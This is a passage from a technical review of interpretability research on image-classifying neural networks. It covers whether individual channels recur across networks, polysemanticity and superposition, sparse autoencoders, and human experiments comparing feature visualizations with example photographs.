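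Their experiment with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each channel during training, is more direct evidence. Adding it to AlexNet raised accuracy slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but significantly reduced the number of concept detectors. Two networks with ReLUs and nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ a good deal in how readable their channels are. Zhou and colleagues suspect the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it trains.

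### Do separately trained networks learn the same channels?

If the task and the ReLUs together determine the axes, networks trained from different random starts should end up with similar channels, though in a different order. Researchers can test this by comparing channels across networks, without having to name what any channel detects.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four AlexNets on ImageNet from different initial weights, and all four reached similar accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). For each channel in one network, they looked for the channel in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over the validation images. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship.

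| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels with no match above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

Most channels in the first two layers therefore have a recognizable counterpart, but most in the last three do not. This fits poorly with the ReLU explanation, because Network Dissection gives its clearest labels in conv5, where three quarters of the channels had no good match.

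Li and colleagues then tried to predict each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. An average of 4.7 channels was enough in conv1, and 2.5 in conv2. They concluded that small groups of channels in different networks cover the same range of patterns but divide it differently. For example, one network might use six channels for faces where another uses five.

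A label such as "curve" can recur across networks even when the exact channels don't. For example, one network's ten curve channels could prefer angles of 0, 36, 72 degrees and so on, while another's prefer 18, 54, 90 and so on. Both sets would be readable and do the same job, but few channels would match closely. Zhou and colleagues retrained their scene network from three new starting points and found about the same number of detectors each time, which is compatible with this account.

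Later work confirms that networks share much of their content but doesn't settle whether they share axes. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which a single linear layer (plus a constant) could match the internal activations of convolutional networks that differed only in their random initialization. But a linear layer can include a rotation, so a good fit is not evidence that individual channels correspond.

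Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that a rotation does affect. It also fixes a weakness in picking the best partner for each channel, which is that a very wide network contains a good partner for almost anything. Their score is

s = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · corr(i, j)

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the match between channel i of one network and channel j of the other. Every channel in a network must receive the same total share. Suppose one network has channels a and b, and another has a, b, c and d, all uncorrelated with each other. Picking the best partner for each channel of the first network gives a perfect 1. Soft matching gives 0.5, because half of the second network has no counterpart.

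Using this measure, Khosla and Williams found that the responses of individual units match across networks more closely than expected by chance, even in deep layers. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to networks with different designs and training objectives, and to comparisons between networks and brains. They also report that the shared axes have practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons at a time. These advantages could be a second reason, besides ReLU, for axes to recur.

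Brown and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They paired the channels of separately trained networks as well as possible and measured the average correlation between pairs while making the networks up to 32 times wider. The correlation hardly changed and stayed well below 1. In all but the narrowest networks, trained pairs of networks matched less well than pairs with random weights, possibly because untrained channels respond to generic properties such as overall brightness and training makes them specialize in different ways.

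The two sets of results are compatible, because channels can match better than chance and still be far from identical. The differences matter more to someone who hopes to label a channel in one network and reuse the label in another. Brown and colleagues also found that giving two networks the same first two blocks of layers, already trained and frozen, made their later channels much more alike. Some of the mismatch in deep layers therefore comes from differences in the early layers.

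*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) tested whether the shared axes help a network do its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, pushing one layer of each toward or away from the channels of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed toward the reference were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

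They take this as support for the ReLU explanation, but a simpler one is possible. The reference network presumably contained useful features, so copying it would help and avoiding it would hurt, whichever axes it used. A better control would push a third group toward a rotated copy of the reference, which holds the same information along different axes.

A mathematical result explains when axes have to recur. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, start from the bend in a ReLU's output where its input crosses zero. No linear map can straighten a bend. So if two networks match up to a linear map both before a layer's ReLUs and before the next layer's, their bends must fall in the same places. Each channel whose bend affects the next layer on the task's images must then have a counterpart in the other network, apart from a scale factor. If solving the task takes at least m such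 channels in a layer of d, the share with a counterpart is at least

m / d

In a layer of 256 channels where the task needs only 64, the theorem guarantees counterparts for a quarter of them.

They also proved that, with rare exceptions, a match at the last layer implies a match at earlier layers. The networks must be minimal, which roughly means that no channel duplicates what others do. We don't know whether trained networks come close to that, but the mismatches that Li and colleagues and Brown and colleagues measured suggest that many don't. The theorems are also about which channels contribute to the task, so a channel could be indispensable and recur in every network, yet detect something people have no word for.

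Yamins and Nayebi discuss a measurement that may explain part of the earlier disagreement. Linear maps between AlexNet-like networks trained from different starting points fit well before each ReLU and much worse after it. Li and colleagues fitted their maps after the ReLU. Their maps for conv3 to conv5 worked poorly even with no penalty on the weights, and they couldn't explain why.

### How well does a label fit?

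The evidence that channels are more readable than random directions depends on how Network Dissection assigns labels, and it can only assign labels that Broden contains. Broden merges labels that differ only in position, such as "left" and "top", so Network Dissection can't distinguish a channel for left-facing dogs from one for right-facing dogs. It would also have no good label for the high-low frequency detectors. In one case, people described a channel as responding to horizontal lines, but Network Dissection labeled it "crosswalk".

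A low score can therefore mean that a channel has no clear meaning or that Broden has no label for that meaning. This makes the counts of readable channels too low, particularly in early layers. It matters less for the rotation test, which used the same labels before and after rotation, unless the rotated directions somehow tend to match concepts that Broden leaves out.

The choice of measure also matters. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a channel that responds to pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The channel is active on the dogs and the cat.

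| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too general, and the second gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. Only IoU scores "pet", the correct label, above the other three. People use the first measure when they look at a channel's top images and ask whether a label fits them. Szegedy and colleagues relied on that kind of inspection, as did the raters who checked Network Dissection's labels.

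Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. In one, they removed a random half of a correct label's positive cases. In the other, they added random false cases until the label applied to twice as many inputs. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. To pass, a measure's score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

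Only five measures passed both tests, including IoU and correlation. Judging by the most active inputs alone failed completely, because the score never fell when false cases were added. Plain accuracy failed both tests. If a channel is active on 0.5% of images, a label that applies to no image is still 99.5% accurate.

These results support the use of IoU in the rotation test, but passing is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose correct labels they knew. Correlation was best at ranking right labels above wrong ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for the top-images measure. They think IoU does worse than correlation because it reduces every activation to "on" or "off", which discards the difference between weak and strong responses. Even a label that fits well doesn't show whether the network needs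 the channel. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) investigates that question by switching units off.

A label can also be too specific because the channel responds to several unrelated things. If a channel is active on cats and on cars, every image of a cat activates it, so the label "cat" gets a perfect score on the second measure in the table even though it leaves out the channel's response to cars.

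## What happens when one channel responds to unrelated things?

Researchers call a channel polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated things. The best-known example is channel 55 of mixed4e, whose diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues say it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that these share some subtle property, because the optimized images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately.

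A channel can respond to things that look different without being polysemantic. For example, some channels respond to both left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads, which are different patterns but the same kind of object. A person has to judge whether two triggers are related, and this is easier for cats and cars than for cats and foxes.

Polysemantic channels make circuits much harder to interpret. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one grid of weights represents 25 connections, which a researcher can't consider separately.

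A single optimized image can show only one of the unrelated things a channel responds to, because the channel objective doesn't reward showing the others. Someone who saw only one picture of a cat would label channel 55 a cat detector.

### Three features in two channels

The usual explanation for polysemantic channels is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two channels and represents a cat's face as (1, 0), the front of a car as (0, 1) and a dog's head as (0.7, 0.7). The next layer can still separate them if it has one channel for each feature, which uses that feature's direction as its weights and subtracts 0.7 before the ReLU.

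| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Next layer: cat | Next layer: car | Next layer: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Faint cat and faint car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

The arrangement works as long as only one of the three appears at a time. A faint cat with a faint car produces the same activations as a dog, so later layers can't distinguish the two cases. A clear cat with a clear car gives (1, 1), and the next layer then detects the cat and the car but also falsely detects a dog.

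Channel 1 responds to cats and dogs, but its picture shows only a cat. If each position in the image has room for one head, an image full of cats gives the channel an average activation of 1, an image full of dogs gives 0.7, and an even mixture gives 0.85, so replacing any dog with a cat raises the average. The nine photographs that activate the channel most would probably all show cats too. To find the dogs, a researcher would have to look at photographs that activate the channel moderately, or optimize several images with the diversity term. The diversity term would produce a dog only if the reward for variety outweighed the 0.3 drop in activation.

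The example assumes that the activations for two objects add up when both are present. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a vision transformer. The activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball closely resembled the activations for a picture of both. The same was true of real photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. The paper reports that the effect was statistically significant over ten further examples, and that adding the images' pixels did not produce it. The sample is small, but the results suggest that addition is a reasonable approximation.

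### Why rare features are cheap to store

The amount of interference that superposition causes depends on how often features appear together. Suppose each of the three features appears at a given position with probability p, independently of the others.

| p | At least one feature present | Two or more present | Share of occupied positions with a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 50% | 57% |
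| 0.1 | 27.1% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 2.97% | 0.03% | 1% |

Most of what the layer stores is ambiguous when features are common. But if each feature appears at one position in a hundred, the layer can represent a third feature with errors at only about one in a hundred of the positions that contain any feature. Most objects are rare, since few photographs contain a cat's face and fewer contain one at any particular position.

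Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can discover this bargain. They trained very small networks to compress a list of n features, x, into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b holds constants. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the m most important ones and discarded the rest. As Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer, the networks began to store more than m of them. With five equally important features in two dimensions, the feature directions pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

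The pentagon works because the ReLU can remove the interference between features. If one of the five features has strength 1, multiplying by WᵀW gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying the ReLU leaves only the correct feature. Interference can be much weaker in a real layer. Olah and colleagues point out that a space with n axes can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

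These small networks show that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but we can't conclude from them that it is why channel 55 responds to cats and cars, because nobody knows the true list of features in InceptionV1.

### Other reasons for a mixed channel

Olah and colleagues consider the rival explanation that the network detects cats and cars through shared steps and cannot separate them. Their evidence against it is that mixed4c has a car detector, but the next layer spreads that feature over dog channels. The network had already separated cars from everything else and did not need to mix them again, so they conclude that the mixing is in some sense deliberate. This is good evidence about cars in one network, but it does not show how many other polysemantic channels arose in the same way.

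Another explanation doesn't require a shortage of channels. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, model images as the product of hidden variables z, such as how much cat or car is present. They prove that if a classifier has at least as many units as the labels require, its best possible activations are a linear function of those variables:

a = Az

(There can also be an extra part that doesn't affect the classification.) Any mixture A that the output layer can undo works equally well. A layer with plenty of channels might therefore mix cats and cars in every channel just because the task doesn't prevent it.

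This freedom disappears under two further conditions, that activations can't be negative and that training favours small ones. Suppose a cat and a car are both present at strength 1. With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations are 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. With the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the activations are 1.6 and 0.8, and their squares add up to 3.2. Directions without negative entries are at right angles only if they share no channel, so the sum of squares is smallest when every feature has its own channel. Zhou and Klindt prove this for a layer with exactly as many units as variables, given some assumptions about how the variables are distributed.

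Zhou and Klindt found the same in simulations, where networks with a ReLU gradually came to represent one variable per unit when the variables were sparse and never negative. Units kept mixing variables without the ReLU or when the variables were not sparse. This may help explain why a ReLU alone doesn't guarantee readable channels, since the features must also have the right statistics.

The account also predicts that a unit with a single meaning should have a counterpart in other networks. Zhou and Klindt tested this on four ImageNet-trained networks, using an automated score for how interpretable each unit is. In all 12 comparisons from one network to another, units with higher scores had closer matches. This correlation could have other causes, but it suggests that the channels people can interpret are also the most likely to recur in other networks.

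A different set of axes would separate features that a layer has only mixed, but separating features in superposition requires more directions than the layer has channels.

Composition, in which independent features combine to describe an object, is also easy to mistake for superposition. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the inner workings of neural networks, distinguishes the two. A red ball, for example, might activate one channel for red and another for round. The network represents the ball with two channels, but each channel still responds to only one feature.

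### Directions from clusters and factors

If channels mix features, a researcher can look for directions that don't mix them. Klindt and colleagues did this with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They ran the small photographs of CIFAR-10 through a ResNet50 and averaged each of the 256 channels in an early layer over its positions, which gave a list of 256 numbers for each photograph. They then grouped these lists with k-means and used the centre of each group as a new direction.

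To compare these directions with channels, the researchers took the five images that most activated each one and measured how alike they were, using a separate network trained to judge visual similarity. For early layers, this kind of measurement predicted people's choices in an earlier experiment moderately well. The clustered directions scored higher than the channels, and higher than directions from a sparse autoencoder and from three methods of factorizing activations (principal component analysis, independent component analysis and non-negative matrix factorization).

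Adding two channels together usually gave a less coherent set of top images than the better channel gave alone, but a good fraction of pairs gave a more coherent set. Channels whose top images were already coherent gained the least, as expected if those channels already matched single features.

Two findings call for caution about these results. The advantage of clusters was largest when Klindt and colleagues measured similarity by colour alone, and smaller when they measured it by class label. More importantly, they found a gap between channels and clusters even in networks with random weights, so some of the advantage may come from the clustering rather than from anything the network has learned.

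### Splitting a channel by what feeds it

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) keeps the channel but divides it into several "virtual" ones. The method takes the images that activate the channel most, estimates how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the activation on each image, and groups the images by those contributions.

Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 on four images, and its inputs include a whisker channel and a wheel channel.

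| Image | Activation | From whiskers | From wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Black cat | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Taxi | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sports car | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The channel activates for both cats and cars, but its inputs contribute differently to the activation in each case, so the images can be separated by those contributions. Each group of images then defines a virtual channel, which is computed from only the inputs typical of that group.

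Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to ResNets trained on ImageNet. They used CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to judge whether the images in each group belonged together. Grouping by contributions separated the meanings better than grouping by activations. The method suits someone who already has a circuit diagram and wants to split one confusing node. But if a network has spread its car feature over a dozen dog channels, splitting each channel gives a dozen fragments of a car detector, and the researcher still has to notice that the fragments belong together.

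### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder looks at the whole layer at once. It rewrites the activations a at one position as a constant b plus a sum of learned directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ that can't be negative:

a ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training reduces the sum of this approximation's error and a penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ, that favours explanations with few active directions. In the two-channel example, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could mean one dog at strength 1, or a cat and a car at 0.7 each. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty favours the dog. The dog is usually correct, but the autoencoder will also encode a photograph of a faint cat and a faint car as a dog.

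In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained autoencoders on the five early layers that Olah's group had sorted into families. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many directions as inputs. Several hard-to-label channels turned out to contribute to more specific features.

| Channel | Features that it helps represent |
|---|---|
| conv2d1 44, which Olah's group couldn't categorize | Brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts, complex Gabor patterns |
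| mixed3b 376, boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | A general boundary; a boundary with fur |
| mixed3b 359, curves at two very different angles | A curve at one angle; a curve at the other; both together |

Some of these features respond to curves at angles between those the curve channels respond to, which Gorton confirmed with drawn curves. This is the best evidence that the features are more than a convenient description. Visualizing each channel would have missed these in-between features.

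The third feature for channel 359 is as mixed as the channel itself. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had failed to separate the two curves, so she trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that the number of meanings a channel appears to have depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

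Gorton presents these cases as examples she believes are typical, not as a systematic test. For mixed3a and mixed3b, she also trained autoencoders on only one of the parallel branches in each block, expecting features to stay within a branch. In later autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b, many features were spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features spread over more than one layer, which an autoencoder trained on a single layer would capture only in part.

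### From single directions to blocks

The more recent *Structuring Sparsity* questions whether one direction is enough for one feature. It treats both the curve channels and Gorton's curve features as fragments of a single block of directions. The block could use up to 16 dimensions, but as a drawn curve turned through a full circle, three patterns accounted for 89% of the block's variation. One repeats every 360 degrees (59%), one every 180 degrees (18%) and one every 120 degrees (12%).

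Double-curve channels that mainly follow the 180-degree pattern may be measuring one property, the curve's angle, while ignoring which way the curve bulges, rather than storing two unrelated features. If so, splitting such a channel into two single-curve features would break up something that the network uses as a unit.

The same researchers tested the method on artificial data made by adding together known shapes, such as circles and spheres, in a larger space. An ordinary autoencoder's best match for a shape reproduced about 53% of its variation, whereas a block reproduced 93% to 97%. The data followed the assumptions behind the blocks, so the result mainly shows that the method works when those assumptions hold. In DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had room for 16. Some responded to lighting and shadows rather than to particular objects.

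Single directions can still be useful, particularly near a network's output. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an autoencoder on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. He found a feature for churches and edited the network's final weights to suppress it. Accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, with little effect on the other classes. Another feature was active for both churches and petrol pumps, but the photographs show tower-like objects, including old column-shaped pumps, so the feature need not be polysemantic.

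### Do people find the new units clearer?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared channels with learned directions in *Local vs distributed representations*, later retitled *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They reasoned that people should find a learned direction easier to interpret than a channel if the direction isolates one visual pattern and the channel mixes several. Many researchers already believed this, but there was little evidence for it. Because it is difficult to test at scale whether people understand a network, Colin and colleagues measured how ambiguous the images for each channel or direction were to a person.

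In three experiments with 560 participants, people found the learned directions easier to interpret than individual units, especially in the deepest layers. This fits superposition, since deep layers have to represent many specific objects that rarely appear together. These human judgements are stronger evidence than an automated similarity score. But a set of images can be unambiguous without showing what the network uses, so the result is better evidence that learned directions are easier to interpret than that they are the network's true parts.

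Later studies extended this kind of evaluation. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports human tests of six vision foundation models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) evaluates vision autoencoders automatically by first turning image regions into captions.

### Are learned directions unique?

A network's channels are fixed once training ends, so two people who open the same copy of InceptionV1 will find the same channel 55. This is an advantage over directions learned by an autoencoder, which are not part of the network and can differ between two autoencoders trained on the same layer.

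In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the list of features gets longer. They moved features between language-model autoencoders of different sizes. Some features in the larger autoencoder added information that the smaller one had missed, so the smaller list was incomplete. Others were variants of features the smaller one already had.

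Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the first one's directions, which broke many features into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into scientist, Germany and famous person. The features in a larger autoencoder are therefore not necessarily simpler or more basic. They doubt that training ever larger autoencoders will produce one correct list of features, and they aren't sure such a list exists.

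The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random initial weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model, changing only the initial weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction within about 45 degrees of it. The table compares three kinds of autoencoder with similar numbers of active features. The third column covers features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and the fourth covers features that reappeared in at most 5%.

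| Type | Variation explained | Nearly always reappeared | Almost never reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK, which keeps only the 64 largest strengths | 89% | 52% | 10% |

In this comparison, the types that described the activations more accurately were less repeatable. Longer training helped, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion training examples.

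The autoencoder's design also matters, because each type can isolate only features with a certain geometry, as *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows. A ReLU autoencoder needs a flat boundary between a feature and everything else. A TopK autoencoder can separate features by angle, but it allows every input the same number of active directions, so it handles features badly if some need more dimensions than others. Changing the type can therefore reveal some features and hide others in the same network.

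### Replies to the objection

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, though numerous, matter less than the stable ones. Removing stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

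Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Suppose one autoencoder places three directions in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another places them at 60, 180 and 300. Every direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so all three count as missing, even though both sets describe the same plane. The finding supports using blocks, because a block can stay the same when the directions inside it rotate. The researchers caution that they haven't shown every unstable feature arises this way.

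Another remedy is to pool the features of several autoencoders, keep those that reappear most often, and train briefly from there. An autoencoder built this way explained nearly as much of the variation as an ordinary one, with far fewer unstable features. All of these findings come from language models, so the exact percentages may not apply to convolutional image networks.

Zhou and Klindt reply with a theorem that the true features can be recovered if no set of 2k or fewer feature directions contains one that is a weighted sum of the others, where k is the maximum number of features active at once. In the two-channel example, any two of the directions for cat, car and dog are independent, but the three together are not, because the dog direction is 0.7 times the cat direction plus 0.7 times the car direction. The condition therefore holds when only one feature can be active at a time (k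 = 1) and fails when two can be. In their simulations, dictionary learning without labels recovered features that correlated with the true ones at about 0.86 when one was active at a time, and did worse as more became active.

This gives a principled reason to expect sparse methods to work, but a researcher can't check the condition on a real photograph without already knowing the features. The theorem also covers only the parts of the representation that affect classification, and it assumes that training has found the best possible solution.

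The most practical response is not to expect one correct unit. Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against units at other levels. Gorton's test with drawn curves is a good model, because a feature that was only an artifact of the autoencoder would not be expected to fill a gap between known curve channels.

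A good-looking explanation isn't a sufficient test of a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the features didn't reappear between runs, but automatically generated explanations of them could still score well.

### The new units still need pictures

Replacing channels with learned directions doesn't replace feature visualization, because a list of 256 weights is no easier to read than a channel. The objective for a direction d is

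(1/N) Σₚ d · a(p)

where a(p) lists the activations of all channels at position p, and N is the number of positions. When d is a single channel, this is the channel objective.

Gorton visualized her features with the 2017 method, using the Lucent library. She first had to correct Lucent's copy of InceptionV1, because small differences in one normalization step changed the network's behaviour significantly. When Flovik optimized an image for a golf-ball feature, the image changed from noise to circles to a dimpled ball. *Structuring Sparsity* used MACO to make images for a series of points within one block, and the images changed gradually from cabbage leaves to cauliflower.

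The regularizers therefore affect these pictures just as they affect pictures of channels, and superposition adds another complication. In the two-channel example, the dog direction (0.7, 0.7) gives a dog a score of 0.98. But a patch that combined a clear cat with a clear car would have activations of (1, 1) and score 1.4. Such a patch may never occur in a photograph, which is why the network can store the three features in two channels. The optimizer can produce any image that raises the score, so its best picture of the dog direction could be part cat and part car.

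## Do the images help people predict what a channel will do?

A picture of a channel is useful if studying it lets someone predict how the channel will respond to a new photograph. Researchers measure this with a forced-choice task, a method from the psychology of perception. A participant sees reference images for one channel, then two new photographs, and picks the one they think activates the channel more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

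People score higher on a two-choice task than the share of answers they know, because about half of their guesses are right. Suppose a person knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. The expected score is then k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 82% means knowing the answer in 64% of trials, and a score of 60% means knowing it in 20%.

### Optimized images against photographs

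Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of this kind on hidden channels, using InceptionV1, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. For each channel, participants saw nine images that activate it very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. In some trials the images were feature visualizations made with the 2017 recipe, using the channel objective and the diversity term, and in others they were ImageNet photographs.

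To find out how well people could do at best, Borowski and colleagues took the two test photographs from opposite ends of each channel's activation range and told participants after each answer whether it was right. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels.

| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% |
| Feature visualizations | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |

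Feature visualizations carry information about a channel, but the photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline, carried more. With photographs, participants were also more confident in their correct answers and gave those answers 3.7 seconds faster on average.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images. The table shows two of its four arrangements. Photographs also did better in the other two.

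| References shown | Feature visualizations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 65% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

The second row shows results from an experiment with the same setup as the first. The score for photographs hardly changed, but the score for feature visualizations was ten points lower, so the size of the gap between the two is less certain than its direction. Ten of the 23 participants were experts, and they did no better than the others.

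The first experiment also addressed the suspicion that published pictures show only the best channels. Borowski and colleagues or *Feature Visualization* had singled out nine of its 45 channels as easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these, but the difference was not significant for either kind of reference. With only nine such channels and ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, though it would probably have detected a large one.

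One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. A participant can match one photograph of a dog on a lawn to nine others without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass. Borowski and colleagues reply that these images are meant to explain how a network handles natural inputs, so natural inputs are the right test. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't show whether the participants knew what made the channel respond or only what usually accompanies its response.

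### Testing the claim about causes

The main argument for optimizing images is that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes", according to *Feature Visualization*. If so, someone who has studied a channel's feature visualizations should be able to predict how its activation will change when part of a photograph is covered. For a channel that detects dogs' heads, covering the head should lower the activation a lot, while covering the lawn should hardly affect it.

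Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, built an experiment around this prediction. They prepared each trial as follows:

1. Take a photograph that strongly activates the channel.
2. Cover part of it with a square of 90 × 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath, and record the activation. Repeat this for every possible position of the square.
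3. Keep two copies of the photograph, one with the square where the activation stays highest and one with the square where it falls lowest.

Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the channel, along with the two copies, and picked the copy they thought activated the channel more. The experiment covered 18 channels of InceptionV1, two from each of the nine blocks. Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw a different kind of reference image.

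| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 68% |
| Photographs | 66% to 67% |
| Five photographs and four feature visualizations | 66% to 67% |
| Photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

The group without references did significantly worse than the other four, which did not differ significantly from one another. Feature visualizations helped, but no more than photographs did. In this test, a mixture of the two was no better than photographs alone, which weakens the common defence that feature visualization should supplement dataset examples rather than replace them.

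People score above chance even without references, at 60%, because they can guess which part of a photograph matters. Zimmermann and colleagues tried two simple rules that ignore the channel. One picks the copy whose square hides less of the main object, and the other the copy whose square covers the less varied area, such as plain sky. Both rules scored about 63%, only a few points below people with references.

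The result is harder to interpret because the task may not be sensitive enough to distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one. The blurred photographs marked the most important patch in all nine references, which is close to what optimization is supposed to reveal, but they helped no more than ordinary photographs. Two of the researchers who had designed the task also took it, and they scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

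The task was difficult partly because, in some photographs, the two squares had similar effects on the activation. Accuracy tended to rise as the difference between them grew. Each square also covers about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image, so it can separate a dog from a lawn but not a snout from the fur around it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large causal advantage for feature visualizations, but it could have missed a small one, or one that concerns finer details.

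### Are larger networks easier to read?

Researchers could use Borowski's first task to compare networks. There was reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to interpret, because a network with more channels has less need to store several features in each, and networks trained on more data make more humanlike decisions.

In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues tested 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and were trained on datasets of about a million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

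With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, were harder. More accurate networks were no easier to interpret than less accurate ones.

The researchers tested feature visualizations only on the seven networks that weren't transformers, because they found no method for transformers that they could justify. Settings chosen for InceptionV1 worked badly on other networks, so they searched for a suitable diversity weight for each unit and required the images to activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. Photographs still helped people predict better than the visualizations did on all seven networks, so the original result is not limited to InceptionV1 or to one choice of settings.

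People predicted channel responses significantly better from feature visualizations of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial noise than from those of an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the observation by Engstrom and colleagues that such networks give clear pictures without a regularizer, and adds evidence that the pictures are also informative. But photographs were still far more helpful, even for this network.

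Another weakness of feature visualizations is that people often have no way of telling when they have misinterpreted an optimized image. When participants saw photographs, they were more often right when they felt sure, for almost every network, but with feature visualizations this was true of two networks at most.

### Less extreme photographs

All the scores so far come from test photographs at the extremes of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried less extreme test photographs, with the same references, on two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with captions by the CLIP method. In the least extreme version, the strongly activating test photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. This is still a strong response, but about 12,000 photographs in a collection of 1.2 million would produce a stronger one.

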